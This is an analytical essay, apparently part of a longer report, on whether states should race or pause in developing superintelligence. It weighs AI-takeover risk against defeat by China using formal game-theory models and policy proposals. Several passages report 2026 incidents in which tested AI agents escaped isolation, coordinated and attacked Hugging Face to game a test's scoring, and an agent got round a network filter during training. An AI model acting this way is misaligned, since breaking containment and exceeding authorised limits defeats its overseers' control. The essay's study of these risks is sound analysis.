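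Some people who take the long-run view still worry about AI takeover. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that it makes sense to prevent unaligned AI from controlling resources even for a utilitarian concerned mainly with the enormous scale of the future, though he did not give the argument there. But on the long-run view, an AI that killed everyone alive and then created a magnificent civilisation of its own could rank above a permanent, moderately pleasant Chinese empire, a conclusion few of the people affected would accept.

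## How much takeover risk is worth running to avoid defeat?

Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be far worse than defeat might still accept a small risk of takeover to escape a near-certain defeat. Patients make a similar choice when they agree to a dangerous operation. Deciding how small the risk has to be is harder, and a government that thinks it is losing the race may not decide calmly.

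### "Better dead than Red"

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that "Better dead than Red" thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. They liken several powers gambling in this way to a global game of Russian roulette. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of Scale AI at the time.

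They would prefer governments to stay close to the limit Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test. He thought it should not go ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. A 15% risk of losing control of AI would be 50,000 times that limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues place this exchange after Germany's defeat, but Compton recalled discussing the danger with Robert Oppenheimer in 1942, when Germany might still have built the bomb first. So Compton apparently kept to a very strict limit even when losing the war was a real possibility. But calculations put the risk below that limit, so nobody had to make a hard choice, and we don't know what Franklin Roosevelt would have done if the physicists had told him the risk was 1%.

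### The "suicide region"

In January 2026, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an article predicting that governments will race even if they know the technology is unsafe. A company would not build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But in an AI race, everyone shares the risk of extinction and only the winner gets the prize, so each side prefers the gamble to certain defeat. The article calls this the "suicide region".

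Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal version. Suppose AGI is worth $V$ to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs $I$, it is safe with probability $\pi$, and a disaster costs each side $D$. The two sides then get

$$\text{Leader} = \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower} = -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. For example, if $V$ is 100, $I$ is 10, $D$ is 1,000 and $\pi$ is 85%, the leader gets −75 and the follower gets −150. If $D$ rises to 10,000, the leader gets −1,425 and the follower gets −1,500, so leading is still better by 75. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a worse war gives it more reason to wait.

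The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. In the first case, deploying is better only if the state thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to deploy, because the expected loss from waiting is then more than 75. In the second case, the threshold is 95%. A worse disaster therefore does make it rational to wait in more situations. Tan replies that once a race is under way, each side should assume the other will accelerate. That may be true, but it is a claim about what governments believe, and better information could change those beliefs.

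His most worrying result concerns states that trust themselves more than their rivals. Suppose a government thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 85% and its rival's with probability 75%. Following now means a loss of 250 when $D$ is 1,000, and the government should deploy first if it sees more than a 30% chance that its rival will. The extra incentive to deploy first grows with $D$, so the governments most afraid of a takeover may be the keenest to race. Amodei's warning that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI could strengthen this incentive in Washington, and Chinese officials could easily think the same about American companies.

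### Enmity

How much risk a state will take also depends on how much it minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls this "enmity" ($e$). In the paper's model, a team values its own success at 1, a rival's safe success at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0. At $e=0$, the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster that destroys everyone.

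Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's caution is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams, each with a random skill between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, $e=1$ | Chance of disaster, $e=0.5$ |
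|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A state's belief that it could recover from defeat should have the same effect, since it makes a rival's victory seem less terrible. Public claims that the loser will never recover may therefore be making both sides less careful.

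The table also shows that teams can be safer if they know less about their relative positions, because two teams that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of $e$ above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, so their model doesn't cover anyone who literally believes "Better dead than Red".

### When would a state pause?

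*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, assigns disaster a separate cost, which can be much larger than the cost of losing. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat $1-W$, and uncontrolled superintelligence $-C$. The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 (losing is no worse than winning) to 1 (winner takes all), and $C$ has no upper limit.

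The expected payoff for state $i$ against state $j$ is

$$EU_i = P(i\text{ wins})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C]+P(i\text{ loses})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C]$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the state's AI is safe if the state wins. A pausing state has $s=1$. Roussel and colleagues give a racing state $s=0.85$, or a 15% risk of disaster.

Racing also makes victory more likely. Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning if both states do the same thing. A racing state's chance against a pausing rival is $P_R$, and a pausing state's chance against a racing rival is $P_S$:

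$$P_R=\frac{P}{P+(1-P)e^{-B}} \qquad P_S=\frac{P}{P+(1-P)e^{B}} \qquad B=\frac{1-s}{\sigma}$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the technology is. When it is low, a small advantage nearly decides who wins. With two evenly matched states and $\sigma=0.1$, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The table gives the chance of each outcome. In these formulas, $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.

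| This state | Its rival | Safe victory | Safe defeat | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Compared with a safe victory, a defeat loses $W$ and a disaster loses $1+C$. If the rival is pausing, racing cuts the chance of defeat by 31.8 percentage points but adds a 12.3% chance of disaster. Pausing is therefore better if

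$$P_R(1-s)(1+C)\ \ge\ (P_R-P)\,W$$

If the rival is racing, pausing reduces the chance of disaster by only 2.7 points, from 15% to 12.3%, and raises the chance of defeat by 27 points. Pausing is then better if

$$P_S(1-s)(1+C)\ \ge\ (P-P_S)\,sW$$

Substituting for $P_R$ and $P_S$ gives two thresholds. A state should join a rival's pause when

$$C\ \ge\ \frac{W}{1-s}(1-P)(1-e^{-B})-1$$

and should pause while its rival races when

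$$C\ \ge\ \frac{sW}{1-s}(1-P)(e^{B}-1)-1$$

These match the final formulas in the preprint's appendix, although an intermediate line in its derivation of the second one contains an algebraic mistake.

If the winner takes all ($W=1$), an evenly matched state should join a pause when $C$ is above about 1.6, but should pause alone only when $C$ is above about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is much smaller ($W=0.3$), it should always join a pause, and should pause alone when $C$ is above about 2.0.

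Only the ratio between the two losses, $(1+C)/W$, affects these decisions. An evenly matched state should join a pause if disaster is at least 2.6 times as bad as defeat, and pause alone if it is at least 9.9 times as bad. This ratio is 1 divided by the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so that model already treated disaster as worse than defeat whenever enmity was below 1. Roussel and colleagues mainly add a choice between racing and pausing, which is closer to the choice governments would face.

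Whether a state should race depends heavily on whether it could recover from defeat. The state in the earlier example would lose 100 units in a permanent takeover and 50 in permanent subordination. If defeat would certainly be permanent, takeover is only twice as bad, so the state should race even if its rival pauses. If it would certainly recover from defeat and lose only 10 units, takeover is ten times as bad, and it should just barely pause even if its rival races. If it thought there was a one-in-five chance that defeat would be permanent, its expected loss from defeat would be 18 units, and takeover would be about 5.6 times as bad. It should then pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races.

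Roussel and colleagues call a situation like the last one "Trust", because mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. *The Manhattan Trap* also describes the race as a trust dilemma. In the situation Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption", both states race even if they would prefer to pause together, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause.

An unequal race can produce a fourth situation, "Subversion". Suppose that one state has an 88% chance of winning if both do the same thing, and that $W=1$, $C=3$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, since it would still have a 62% chance of winning against a racing rival. The rival should race, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. The leader's pause would therefore not stop its rival from racing, but it would lower the chance of disaster from 15% to about 6%.

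Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the two thresholds for evenly matched states with $W=1$ fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives a smaller advantage.

### A pause that can still win

A "pausing" state in this model can still build superintelligence. If both states pause, one of them still wins, and its AI is certain to be safe. Pausing in this sense is closer to very careful development than to the moratorium in the preprint's title. In a real moratorium, neither side would win, so neither would be subordinate to the other while it lasted.

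The difference matters most for a state considering stopping alone. Suppose the rival is certain to win if the state stops. The chance of disaster is then 15% whether the state stops or races, but racing gives it a 42.5% chance of a safe victory and stopping gives it none. It should therefore race however large $C$ is, as long as losing is even slightly worse than winning. $C$ cancels out again, as it does for Tan.

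This would change if stopping made the rival more careful. Suppose a two-sided race carried a 25% risk of disaster and a one-sided race carried 15%. Stopping would then lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points and raise the risk of defeat by 47.5, so it would be worthwhile if disaster was at least 4.75 times as bad as defeat. The case for stopping unilaterally therefore depends heavily on whether the rival would slow down, or at least take more care, without a competitor.

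The model also ends with the first superintelligence, a simplification that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. The loser might later build its own. If each project carried an independent 15% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 28%. But a loser that could still build superintelligence would not be permanently subordinated, and the winner's advantage would be smaller. Setting $W$ at 1 makes sense only if the winner can stop the loser from trying again, or if the winner's economic lead compounds as in Sytsma's worst cases.

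The 15% figure causes another problem because the model uses it both as the risk of disaster and to determine how much speed a state gains by racing. A higher figure therefore makes racing more dangerous but also more likely to succeed. The table gives the thresholds for $C$ when $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and the states are evenly matched, first as the model defines them and then with the speed advantage kept at its original level.

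| Risk of disaster from racing | Join a pause (model) | Pause alone (model) | Join a pause (fixed speed) | Pause alone (fixed speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | Always | 72.7 | Always | 0.7 |

In the original model, a state is much less willing to pause alone when racing carries a 50% risk than when it carries a 5% risk, because a rival that accepts a 50% risk becomes so fast that a pausing state almost certainly loses. When the rival's speed advantage is held fixed instead, greater danger makes pausing alone more attractive. In both versions, greater danger makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, so that conclusion deserves more confidence than the findings about pausing alone.

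Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is small but growing, because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite expert letters, opinion polls and the international AI safety institutes that followed the Bletchley summit in 2023. Most of this is evidence that people think disaster is possible or likely, which affects $s$ rather than $C$, the measure of how bad disaster would be. The political trend is also less steady than they suggest. They mention Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

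### Is the risk really 15%?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They report that median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Respondents to an earlier survey put the combined chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31%.

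None of these figures implies 15%. If half of the researchers say at least 10%, the average could be well above or below 15%. "Bad" outcomes include many that fall short of a takeover. The model requires a comparison between a world in which states race and one in which they pause, and the figures don't provide one. The model also assumes that careful development has no risk. If the risk were 15% when states raced and 12% when they were careful, racing would add only 3 points.

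AI researchers also have no record of predicting takeovers, since none has happened. Their answers show that many of them don't consider the danger absurd, and that they disagree widely. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. But an AI can seek power without getting much of it. Rose Hadshar, whom they quote, concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it was zero.

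The risk also depends on the kind of race. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human, designing their own successors. They think a loss of control would be "highly likely and the default" if this process started at full speed with today's safeguards. Someone who agrees with them should use a figure far above 15% for that kind of race. A race to put slightly better models into factories and government offices might carry a much lower risk.

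The AI incidents of 2026 give more direct evidence about current systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It said that about 700 of them joined the attack, and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

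This incident is good evidence that AI systems can break out of their limits without being told to. It shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, and that a leading company can be slow to notice, which makes it harder to believe that a company in a hurry would catch every problem in time. A government that assumed the risk of takeover was near zero should raise its estimate.

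But the agents were not trying to take over the world, and people stopped them. An AI that breaks rules to do well on a test might never want power for its own sake, and current agents are much weaker than a superintelligence. Getting from an incident like this to 15%, or any other figure for superintelligence, requires assumptions about how such behaviour changes as AI becomes more capable.

Tan predicts that warning shots like this will not stop a race, because the prize for winning stays the same. So far the evidence is mixed. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies supported Amodei's proposal to slow down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). But Trump rejected the idea.

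Given this uncertainty, a government would do better to test its policy against several risk estimates than to settle on 15%. With the speed advantage fixed and $W=1$, joining a rival's pause at a 5% risk is right only if disaster is nearly eight times as bad as defeat. At a 50% risk, it is right even if the two are equally bad. Someone who expects a takeover to cause extinction, and a defeated country to recover eventually, might well want to pause in both cases, but someone who thinks defeat would last forever might not.

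### When states can watch and respond

Other modellers also find that a severe enough danger can make restraint stable. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race. According to Tan, cooperation becomes stable in their model when the danger from misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first, though each side must still expect the other to cooperate. This is close to the "Trust" situation of Roussel and colleagues, who note that the RAND model also includes profits earned along the way and beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

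Tan says his conclusion differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because they consider states that have not yet started to race, while he considers a race already under way. The two situations do differ, but a race takes years, and states can change course during it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time.

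*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research, and the danger grows with the gap. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader can wait for safety research or its rival to catch up, and permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

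They also give a simple test for when both companies would be better off going slowly together. Suppose racing would increase each company's profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research would increase them by 5%. Going slowly is better for both if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. But neither company can permanently subordinate the other, and a disaster costs them only their profits. States would find it harder to slow down if they feared permanent defeat, but they would also have more reason to if they cared about their citizens' lives.

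Trust and monitoring matter too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop for good but can't be sure that the other is rational enough to stop. They race until disaster strikes if they trust each other too little, but almost always stop if they trust each other a lot. Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

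This is consistent with the finding that ignorance can be safer, because the two papers model different situations. Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that learn how skilled their rivals are and then choose once how careful to be. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can see a rival stop and respond. An agreement between states would therefore benefit most from inspections that show whether each side is keeping its promise, and the inspections need not reveal exactly how good each side's models are.

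But companies and governments can hide their newest models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pause is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Chinese models are probably only four to nine months behind American ones, so cheating in secret for that long could let China catch up or let the United States double its lead.

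## Can a lead over China be used to prevent an AI takeover?

Many people who fear defeat by China also fear an AI takeover, and they often recommend that America address both dangers by getting far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. If this works, a country doesn't have to choose between the two dangers, because its lead gives it time to be cautious. But the lead has to be long enough to be useful, and whoever holds it has to be willing to give up some of it.

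### "Cashing in" a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safer during the intelligence explosion, which he expects to be the most dangerous period. It might wait six months for better assurance that its systems were safe, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. He thinks a two-year lead would leave time for this, but that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and America would race ahead for fear that China was about to do the same.

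Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same extra time as a lead. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so a country that cheated by building more would have gained little. An agreement to have no weapons at all would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason.

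By the same reasoning, if being a few months ahead could be decisive, a country that waits six months gives up something it considers enormously valuable. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after waiting that long, but one with a seven-month lead would be only a month ahead, and a government that believed Aschenbrenner would probably not dare to wait.

### Amodei's extra year or two

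Amodei proposed something similar in September 2026. He now thinks that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then.

Amodei sees the problem as urgent because AI has begun to help build its successors and because, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

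His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees, as some bank regulators do. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

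Amodei would accept democracies slowing AI development by no more than their lead over China, and he wants to keep that lead as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) made the plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace development at the frontier. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

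### How much time is there to spend?

Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. By Amodei's rule, democracies acting alone could slow down by only about half a year. A longer slowdown would require a larger lead or slower Chinese progress. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. He said that America is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". On that view, America has no lead to spare for a slowdown.

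ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would reduce America's lead less than this suggests, because Chinese companies rely partly on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have proved, and benefit from leaks. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change.

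China's reliance on copying American work is a good reply to the idea that it would carry on at full speed whatever America did. But if America stopped for a year, Chinese companies could catch up by copying what they had already seen. Copying would take them no further, so they would then have to go on more slowly by themselves, but they might still end up ahead.

Delaying the release of new models would also do little to prevent a takeover. ChinaTalk acknowledges that a delay wouldn't slow the growth of AI's capabilities, since the companies would keep building. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a dangerous system might escape while its developers were still deciding whether to release it.

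### Alexander's estimate

Some safety measures would barely reduce America's lead over China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he considers worth one or two years. The measures he examines include bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

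Alexander estimates that the non-profit organisations METR and Apollo Research run similar tests on $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a company. Training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested allowing 1% of training costs for the total. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects campaigners to ask for next. America could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

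If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and equal multiples are worth equal time, then a 2% increase in costs would set America back three to six days. Alexander admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be many such rules. Ten rules each adding 10% would multiply the cost by 2.6 and set America back five to ten months, which could easily decide a close race.

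He thinks chip sales matter far more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if it allowed sales of advanced chips to China. By the same conversion, a fall from ten times to twice as much would shorten America's lead by eight to 17 months. Safety rules might even help America keep its lead, because measures that make it hard for an AI to escape a data centre also make it hard for spies to get in.

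Alexander's estimate is strong evidence against the claim that any regulation would hand victory to China. It is little help in judging Amodei's proposal, because it covers the cost of tests and paperwork. If a test went badly and the company spent three months fixing the problem, it would lose those three months as well. By Alexander's conversion, giving up half of America's computing power, a severe restriction, would set the country back about four to seven months.

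### Who would slow down?

The US lead over China is shared by companies that are also racing one another. If Anthropic had stopped for six months in 2026, it might still have been ahead of Chinese companies, but it would not have been ahead of OpenAI. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this problem. Anthropic itself has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require agreement among several leading companies in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

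Qian notes that America can widen its lead by restricting China or by advancing its own AI, including by letting AI improve itself. The second method might bring the dangerous period closer. A company that rushed for a year to gain six months, and then stopped for six months, would have gained no extra time overall. The rush might still help, because Amodei argues that researchers learn more from a month of work on a powerful model than from a month on a weak one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on whether anything goes wrong during the rush.

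Amodei accepts part of this objection. He admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, but he hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows others that caution is worthwhile. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's precautions are still far too weak for superintelligence.

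The New Indian Express uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to make a different objection. Amodei's plan resembles the situation they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe changes the laggard's mind, and taking away its chips doesn't increase that fear. A weaker laggard also has more reason to cut corners, but the risk of disaster still falls because the laggard is less likely to win. If the leader's chance of winning an even-handed race rose from 88% to 95%, the risk of disaster while it paused would fall from about 6% to about 3%. In this model, chip controls can therefore make the world safer even if they never persuade China to stop, provided they don't provoke it to do something worse than racing.

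### Tegmark's and Adler's objections

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked Amodei's earlier plan for a coalition of democracies in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but a race to AGI is a suicide race that both sides lose whoever finishes first, because nobody knows how to control AGI. He also argued that if democracies openly tried to win, China would try too, and both sides would skimp on safety. He proposed that each country protect itself by imposing safety standards on its own companies, and that they develop powerful but controllable AI tools in the meantime.

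Tegmark's argument is very strong if alignment is close to impossible in the time available. But if a careful developer could solve it with another year's work, a one-year lead would be valuable, and the race would no longer be suicidal for everyone. Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about whether alignment can be solved in time. Tegmark's proposal also depends on China wanting to restrain its own companies. China has an obvious motive, since an AI that escaped control would threaten the Communist Party's rule, but it would have to agree with Tegmark about the danger.

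The argument made by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doesn't depend on alignment being so hard. Even if America builds a powerful AI first and keeps it under control, he argues, China can still build its own a year later. If the Chinese system could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, it would be a serious threat despite being less capable than America's. China might also lose control of its AI while rushing to catch up, in which case American safety work would have prevented a takeover by America's AI but not one by China's.

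For a lead to protect everyone, America would therefore have to prevent China from ever reaching the dangerous level, or persuade China to stop and then verify that China had done so. Adler points out that researchers have barely studied how one country could verify that another isn't building AGI. America's AI might protect the world against a later, weaker one if its lead is large and growing, but that protection would have to work against every later system, including those that other countries build.

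### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead would be dangerous in itself. They grant supporters of a race their premises that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and want above all to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should not want to race.

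Their first reason is preventive war. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. If the Chinese government saw America getting close to building it, it would expect to lose its main protection, and it could act only before the project was finished. It might attack data centres and chip factories with computer viruses or conventional missiles, and gamble that America would not start a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

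They consider three ways America could avoid this, and reject all three. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no Chinese project to race against. America might keep its project secret, but its electricity use, buildings and supplies would reveal it. China might think it could still win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety.

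A serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan is that the two-year lead that would let America slow down is also the lead most likely to make China attack. Bauschard makes the same point, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought AGI was near. He writes that a huge American lead "could look like a closing window" to them. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-minute attack. If China stole the technology, war would be less likely, but America would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time to make AI safe.

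The second reason is loss of control. A system with a decisive advantage would have to be well ahead of every other AI, which suggests that its abilities had grown very quickly. Developers would have the least time to test their methods during such rapid growth. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption behind the race makes a loss of control more likely and more harmful, but they take no position on how likely it is in general.

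Their third reason is that the few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. A country would have to survive all three dangers to win. If it had a hypothetical 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all would be only 51%.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for one state.

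| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table seems to list the payoffs in the reverse of the usual order. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the text.)

If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth $10p$ on average and racing is worth $2p+(1-p)$. Holding back is therefore better when $p$ is above $1/9$, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

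Inspections often fail because a country that lets foreigners check for one kind of weapon may reveal others. This problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden technology from the permitted kind and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on the forbidden kind. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and nobody would be using superintelligence yet. They would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips.

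### Where the argument is weakest

The trust dilemma depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, which is 2 in the table. If it were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were 11, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. The three dangers are reasons to think the payoff is low, but they can't establish how low, especially as Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely any of them is.

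Another example in the same paper shows how much this matters. In this example, America believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it is about to build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America stops. If losing control and losing to China are equally bad, America should build, because building carries a 10% risk of losing control and stopping carries a 20% risk of losing to China. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China won't build. That standard is far more demanding than one in nine, and meeting it would require very good inspections. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, and including them would lower the standard.

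The claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to recognise is also less plausible now. Companies use the same models to serve customers, write software and help develop the next model. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training the next model looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or make it much more efficient.

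A preventive attack on a nuclear power is also far from certain. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials discussed a strike in 1969, but neither country went ahead. However, both had less to fear than a country losing the AI race might, since a few Chinese bombs would not have made them permanently subordinate to China.

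Finally, the argument applies only to people who expect a sudden and decisive breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman say that someone who wants America to stay somewhat ahead in AI, as in other technologies, can accept all of it. A country might also race because its rival may not take superintelligence seriously until later. If Chinese leaders don't currently believe in it, they are unlikely to bomb data centres to stop it, and America might make a lot of progress before they changed their minds.

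### The company pauses of 2026

American companies slowed down briefly in 2026, after things had gone wrong. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

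Two weeks is about 7% of a lead of six and a half months, and Chinese models were still well behind in November. The pauses are decent evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without losing its lead, but much weaker evidence that stopping makes AI safer. The September incident came after the August pause, so whatever OpenAI fixed in those two weeks did not prevent it. It is also hard to attribute the pauses to the lead over China, because OpenAI was losing ground mainly to Anthropic, and a company might hold back an unreliable product whether or not it had a lead.

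### Talking to Beijing

The governments began to talk in September, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue may not be about superintelligence specifically, since Trump uses the word for AI in general.

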